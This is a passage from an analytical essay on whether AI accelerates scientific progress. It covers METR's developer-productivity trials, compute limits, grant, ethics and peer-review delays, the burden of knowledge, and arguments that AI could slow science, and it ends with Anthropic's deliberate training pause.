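Loss measures only part of AI progress, so a loss that falls seven times as fast doesn't mean that AI improves seven times as fast. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve and pointed out that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve problems. That stage can have a large effect. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared models whose weights anyone can download and found that, when the underlying model's loss stayed the same, ECI scores still rose about half as fast as those of the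 best such models.

OpenAI's scores on broader capability indexes show no break to match the one in its loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that this gap could arise because models differ in how well they use additional output when working on a problem. Until someone explains the gap, the capability indexes are a better guide to how much faster AI is improving.

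### Trials, surveys and agents at work

The best way to measure how much AI helps is to assign its use at random. In early 2025, METR did this with 16 experienced software developers working on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, randomly allowing or barring AI for each task. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a range of 2 to 39 percent. Afterwards, the developers still believed AI had made them faster.

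Those tools are now far out of date. In February 2026, METR published the results of a second experiment with newer ones. Developers from the first trial worked about 18 percent faster with AI, although the uncertainty range still included a slight slowdown. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than in early 2025 but considers the data very weak evidence of its size. It had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part. Some developers also ran several agents at once, so METR could not measure exactly how long each task took.

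Since then, most evidence has come from self-reports. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, compared with about fourfold among Anthropic's staff. METR (2026) judged an earlier Anthropic survey to be weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Self-reports also call for caution because the developers in the 2025 trial were wrong even about whether AI had helped them.

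By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday, according to DeBardeleben, who cites the company's own figures. Experiments per active experimenter had also reached a record, though growth in OpenAI's compute may explain part of the increase. An agent workday measures how long agents ran, so 3.1 of them could be worth much more or much less than 3.1 human workdays.

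Other tests compare models with people on particular research skills. Cunningham and colleagues report that models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but often fail at complex debugging. They also cite an Anthropic comparison of decisions in AI research. The company's Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. But making one good decision is much easier than carrying out a whole project. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI at Anthropic could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers saw signs that it might do so soon.

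### Why faster tasks bring smaller gains in progress

At Anthropic, the gains shrink between writing code and improving models. By the second quarter of 2026, its engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Staff estimated their productivity gain at about fourfold, and METR estimates that the company's models were improving about twice as fast. These figures cover different periods and have different baselines, so the ratios between them are rough, but their order is as expected.

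Some of the additional code is worth little. Engineers who can build a tool in ten minutes will build tools that would not have justified a day's work, and AI may write more lines than an engineer would for the same job. Suppose an engineer used to write one important program a week and now writes two, plus six minor ones, each worth a tenth as much. Her output has risen eightfold by number of programs but only 2.6-fold by value.

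The need to run experiments reduces the gain further. Whitfill and Wu's estimates for raw compute imply that four times as much thinking, with no additional compute, would produce 1.5 to 1.8 times as much research output. That is close to METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, but the match may be a coincidence, because the fourfold figure is probably too high and Anthropic's compute was growing.

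Unlike human researchers, AI researchers also need the same chips as the experiments they design. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Suppose AI did all of a company's thinking, the elasticity were 1 and thinking had a one-third share. The company would get the most research from a fixed stock of chips by giving a third of them to its AI researchers, leaving a third fewer for experiments.

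## Peer review, approval, training and other human institutions

Outside AI companies, researchers also spend a lot of time waiting for funders, ethics committees, reviewers and editors. These waits matter more as research gets faster. In the example of a three-year biomedical project that AI cut to under four months, committees and journals working at their present speed would raise the total to about 11 months.

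### Waiting for money, permission and reviewers

An application to the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) that succeeds on the first attempt typically leads to an award 8 to 20 months after the deadline, according to NIAID's *Timelines & Due Dates*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Enabling Faster Funding Timelines in the National Institutes of Health* reports that writing the application takes more than three months for one of the main types of grant. The money therefore arrives roughly one to two years after the scientist starts writing.

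Preparing a grant application takes much less time than waiting for the decision. For *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review*, Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues (2026) surveyed applicants, reviewers and panel members at two British research councils. The median lead applicant spent 25 days preparing an application, and the median co-applicant spent six. These figures are rough because only 11 percent of the people contacted replied.

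Each application cost about £24,400 in people's time, or 3 percent of the average sum requested. The councils funded only 23 percent of applications, so the total cost came to 13 percent of the money awarded. Applicants bore 89 percent of that cost. Software that drafts a proposal in a day could save much of it, but only if scientists don't use it to submit more proposals. In 2025 the NIH limited lead scientists to six applications a year, after some had submitted more than 40 in a single round, apparently with AI's help.

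Politics can also lengthen the wait. A government shutdown in autumn 2025 delayed NIH review meetings for months. By late March 2026, the National Cancer Institute had set aside about $72 million for new research grants, compared with about $250 million by the same point in past years, according to HealthDay's *Drop in NIH Funding Delays Thousands of Studies*.

Studies of people also need approval from an ethics committee. Timmers, van Dijck and colleagues (2020), in *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol*, followed a single study of brain injuries, which observed patients without testing a treatment on them, through the committees of 66 medical centres in 18 countries. No committee rejected the study, but the median centre waited 114 days for approval. Waits ranged from one day at centres in Serbia and Romania to 535 days at one in Britain.

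Some of the difference came from repeated reviews. The median wait was 98 days where one committee's decision covered the whole country, and 189 days where other centres had to go through a full local review afterwards.

Journals are also slow. *Duration and quality of the peer review process* (Huisman and Smits, 2017) analysed 3,500 review experiences that authors had reported to a website. Accepted papers spent an average of 17 weeks with the journal, usually over two rounds of review, not counting the average of 39 days that authors spent on revisions. Because authors volunteered their reports, the sample may not be representative.

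Writing a review takes about six hours. Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe (2021) chose that figure in *A billion-dollar donation* after comparing surveys whose answers ranged from 5 to 8.5 hours. Reviewers of the same paper work in parallel, so two rounds take about 12 of the 680 working hours in 17 weeks. The other 98 percent is spent waiting for an editor to find reviewers, for the reviewers to start, or for the editor to decide.

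Software that let reviewers work a hundred times faster would therefore save less than two working days. A reviewer who could always start immediately, as an AI system could, would save most of the 17 weeks.

Many scientists avoid the wait by posting a preprint. About two thirds of the preprints on bioRxiv, the main repository for biology, eventually appear in a journal, after a median of five and a half months, according to *The academic impact of Open Science*. Readers can use the results in the meantime, so the delay probably holds back careers more than knowledge. *Hold On Hope*, an April 2026 analysis of cell biology journals, points out that scientists on short contracts still need journal publications, which employers use to judge them.

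### Which delays could be shortened

The table shows how much each wait varies.

| Step | Typical wait | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics approval of one study | 114 days | 1 day to 535 days, by centre |
| Peer review of accepted papers | 17 weeks | 12 weeks in medicine, 25 in economics |
| Submission to publication, cell biology, 2025 | 222 days at the middle journal | 57 to 382 days, by journal |
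| Preprint to journal | 5.5 months in biology | 2 months for COVID-19 treatments, 16 months in parts of mathematics |

Large differences between similar cases suggest that rules and habits cause much of the delay. The ethics figures are the clearest evidence because every committee judged the same study.

Paying referees can also speed up peer review. Huisman and Smits cite a study in which payment cut the median time to a first response from 90 days to 70. The share of authors who waited more than six months fell from 16 percent to 1 percent, and the referees' reports got longer.

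The pandemic had mixed effects on publication speed. In fields related to COVID-19, the average time from submission to acceptance fell from about 130 days to under 100 in 2020, according to *Real-Time Bibliometrics*. But Drzymalla, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19-Related manuscripts*, found that only 20 percent of 39,243 preprints on the disease had been published in a journal. The published ones took a median of 178 days, about as long as biology preprints usually take.

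Some of the delay protects patients. People with serious brain injuries often can't give consent, and several committees asked how relatives would consent for them. Others asked about additional scans and blood samples. These are good questions, but a committee that met weekly could ask them within days. Repeating the full review at each hospital is harder to justify.

A journal that publishes very quickly may also be checking papers too little. *Cells*, the fastest journal in the cell biology analysis, took a median of 57 days to publish a paper. Its output rose steeply and then collapsed, possibly because its reputation suffered. Time spent on grant applications has some value too, since 80 percent of the applicants whom Pollitt and colleagues surveyed said that it helped them refine their ideas.

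AI could prepare the paperwork for most of these decisions in minutes, but a person or institution must still take responsibility for the risk, as DeBardeleben argues. This is a strong argument for keeping a human decision in trials that could injure someone, but it doesn't explain why the decision should take four months. About half of the eight biomedical researchers surveyed by Hebenstreit and colleagues thought a hundredfold speed-up plausible for ethics approval, which seems to support a faster decision.

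### From discovery to use

The longest delay usually comes after publication. In *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (2011), Morris, Wooding and Grant reviewed studies of how long medical research takes to reach patients. Several gave an average of 17 years, but they used different start and end points, so the agreement is partly a coincidence.

The delay can be long even without clinical trials. American power companies began selling electricity in the early 1880s, but electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in the country's factories in 1899 and did not reach half until about 1920. The economic historian Paul David explained that factories gained little by replacing a steam engine with a motor. They gained much more when owners rebuilt them so that each machine had its own motor, and few owners would do that while the old buildings were still usable.

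A constant delay doesn't lower the long-run growth rate. If every idea takes 17 years to come into use, the technology people use improves as fast as the ideas do, only 17 years behind. But the delay would postpone the benefits of a sudden acceleration. If AI produced a century's worth of ideas in ten years, with the same delay, people at the end of that decade would still be using ideas from seven years before it began. Forecasters who predict a century of progress in a decade therefore need to specify whether they mean discoveries or technology in use.

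### The burden of knowledge

Scientists also need years of training before they can contribute anything new. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), the economist Benjamin Jones argued that as knowledge accumulates, each generation must either study for longer or specialise more narrowly, and that narrow specialists need larger teams.

Jones tested this on American patents. The age at which inventors obtained their first patent rose by about 0.6 years a decade. They also became less likely to switch fields, and the average team grew by about 17 percent a decade. Fields with more accumulated knowledge had larger teams and narrower specialists, but their inventors did not start later. Jones suggested that people in such fields specialise more instead of studying for longer. In separate work, he found that the average age at which Nobel Prize winners and great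 inventors made their main contribution rose by about six years over the twentieth century.

These trends could have other causes. Universities may have lengthened their degrees for other reasons, and expensive equipment encourages teamwork. Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2016) used a better test, the collapse of the Soviet Union, which suddenly gave Western mathematicians access to decades of unfamiliar work. Teams then grew more in the areas where Soviet mathematicians had been strongest, as Jones's theory predicts.

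The years scientists lose by starting their careers later explain little of the fall in research productivity. A scientist who starts at 31 instead of 25 and retires at 65 loses 15 percent of her career, while economic growth per unit of research effort has fallen by a factor of about 40 since the 1930s. Narrow specialisation could matter more if it stops scientists from noticing that another field has already solved their problem, but nobody has measured this well.

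AI systems themselves would avoid most of the burden. A developer trains a model once, on the literature of every field, and can then run thousands of copies. Hebenstreit and colleagues point out that such systems need no long introduction to a project and can connect fields whose researchers rarely read each other's work. Some of OpenAI's proofs in 2026 made such connections.

The burden would remain for people who want to understand or supervise the results. If the age at first invention keeps rising by 0.6 years for every decade of progress at the old pace, a century of progress would add six years of training. If that century were compressed into ten years, the increase would arrive during a single generation of students. AI tutors might shorten the training, but AI agents could also take over the routine work that is part of it. DeBardeleben notes that junior scientists develop judgment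 by doing this work, because handling failed runs and imperfect data teaches them which results look wrong. If agents do it instead, laboratories will have to find other ways to teach that judgment.

### Attention in large fields

Even the best-trained scientists can read only so many papers. Johan Chu and James Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, argued that this lets famous papers crowd out new ideas. Readers who can't keep up with all the new papers rely on the ones everybody knows. Authors then have to relate their work to those papers for reviewers to understand it, which makes the famous papers even more famous.

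Chu and Evans analysed about 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations in 241 subjects. When electrical engineering produced about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 0.1 percent of papers received 1.5 percent of the citations. At 100,000 papers a year, the most-cited 0.1 percent received 5.7 percent, and the share of the less-cited half had fallen from 44 percent to just over 20 percent.

The list of most-cited papers in large fields also changed less from year to year. The correlation between one year's ranking of the top 50 and the next year's was about 0.25 in fields with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in fields with 100,000. New papers in large fields were less likely to ever reach the top, and those that did tended to get there quickly rather than by gradually gaining readers.

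These effects are large, but they don't prove that size slows progress. Fields grow over time, so they are usually largest in recent years, when reference lists are longer and search engines put well-cited papers first. Authors often cite a famous paper out of habit, for instance because it introduced a standard method, and spend their time reading newer work. The list of most-cited papers may also stay stable because those papers are right.

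Machine learning is a counterexample. It is among the fastest-growing fields, yet most researchers working on language switched to the transformer, a new neural network design, within a few years of its introduction in 2017. Anyone could run it on a standard test and see that it did better. Crowding may do the most harm in fields that have no such test, where judging a new idea takes patient reading.

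### Whether AI could slow science down

In 1948 the physicist Leo Szilard wrote a satire, which Pollitt and colleagues quote, about a foundation meant to slow science down. The foundation takes the best scientists out of their laboratories to judge grant applications. Everyone else chooses problems that are sure to yield publications, so output rises for a few years before science dries up.

*Could AI slow science?*, a July 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes a similar argument about AI. It starts from what they call the production-progress paradox. The number of papers published each year rose 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, doubling about every 13 years, while progress by any available measure stayed constant or slowed. One of their measures, the share of Nobel-winning discoveries published within the previous 20 years, fell from 90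 percent in 1970 to 50 percent in 2015. This could mean either that great discoveries have become rarer or that committees take longer to recognise them.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect, based partly on Chu and Evans's results, that the growth in papers is itself causing the slowdown. They doubt that a shortage of easy discoveries explains it, because new fields keep supplying more. Universities reward scientists for publishing often, and AI makes that easier. Narayanan and Kapoor compare speeding up production to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is holding up the traffic.

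Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to add errors. Scientists rarely test their software as thoroughly as engineers do, and peer reviewers rarely look at the code. Narayanan and Kapoor report that mistakes in using machine learning had already affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields. They also cite a review of over 400 papers that used AI to diagnose COVID-19, none of which had produced a clinically useful tool.

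Their last concern is that accurate predictions can lead scientists to keep a wrong theory. Astronomers who believed the planets circled the Earth could predict the planets' positions well by adding more small circles to each orbit. A machine-learning model that fits the data equally well might likewise remove the incentive to look for a better explanation.

One objection is that the essay describes the AI of mid-2025, whereas people who forecast a century of progress in a decade mean future systems that can carry out whole research projects. A language model that helps a scientist write a third more papers adds to the backlog, but a system that finds a cure contributes more than extra papers.

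Events in 2026 support both sides. In mathematics, AI produced hundreds of manuscripts and settled 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in six months, so production and progress rose together. That is strong evidence against the general claim that AI slows science. In other fields, Narayanan and Kapoor seem closer to the truth. The surge in formulaic health papers, the jump in conference submissions and the NIH's limit on applications all show that institutions are struggling with text that now takes little effort to produce.

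These fields differ mostly in how easily someone can tell a good result from a bad one. A computer can check a proof in a day, but nobody can check a claimed link between a food and a disease that quickly, so a thousand such claims can bury the few that are true. More capable AI would help if it could find the errors, and Narayanan and Kapoor describe early projects that try to do this. AI could also read every new paper, which would make scientists' limited attention less of a constraint. But a model that learned from the existing literature might favour the same famous papers that scientists do, and this needs testing before anyone relies on the model to find neglected ideas.

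### Slowing down on purpose

AI developers have begun to add delays deliberately. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve the company's security and its methods for making models behave as intended. He said that no incident had prompted the decision. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

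The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect of the training delay in a response published in December 2026. Its median estimate was that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, about 5 to 7 percent of the delay.

The estimate depends on the group's model of AI progress, but a large gap is plausible. Postponing one step by six weeks delays the final result by six weeks only if everything else has to wait for that step. Anthropic's smaller experiments are continuing, so its researchers can use what they learn to improve the January run, and its competitors haven't stopped. The six weeks could still be worthwhile if the company uses them to fix serious problems.

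The same reasoning applies to the delays that scientists complain about. Cutting six weeks from a journal's review might bring the next discovery forward by only a few days if other researchers have already read the preprint. But an ethics decision made six weeks sooner can bring a trial's result forward by the full six weeks, because nobody can enrol a patient until the committee approves.
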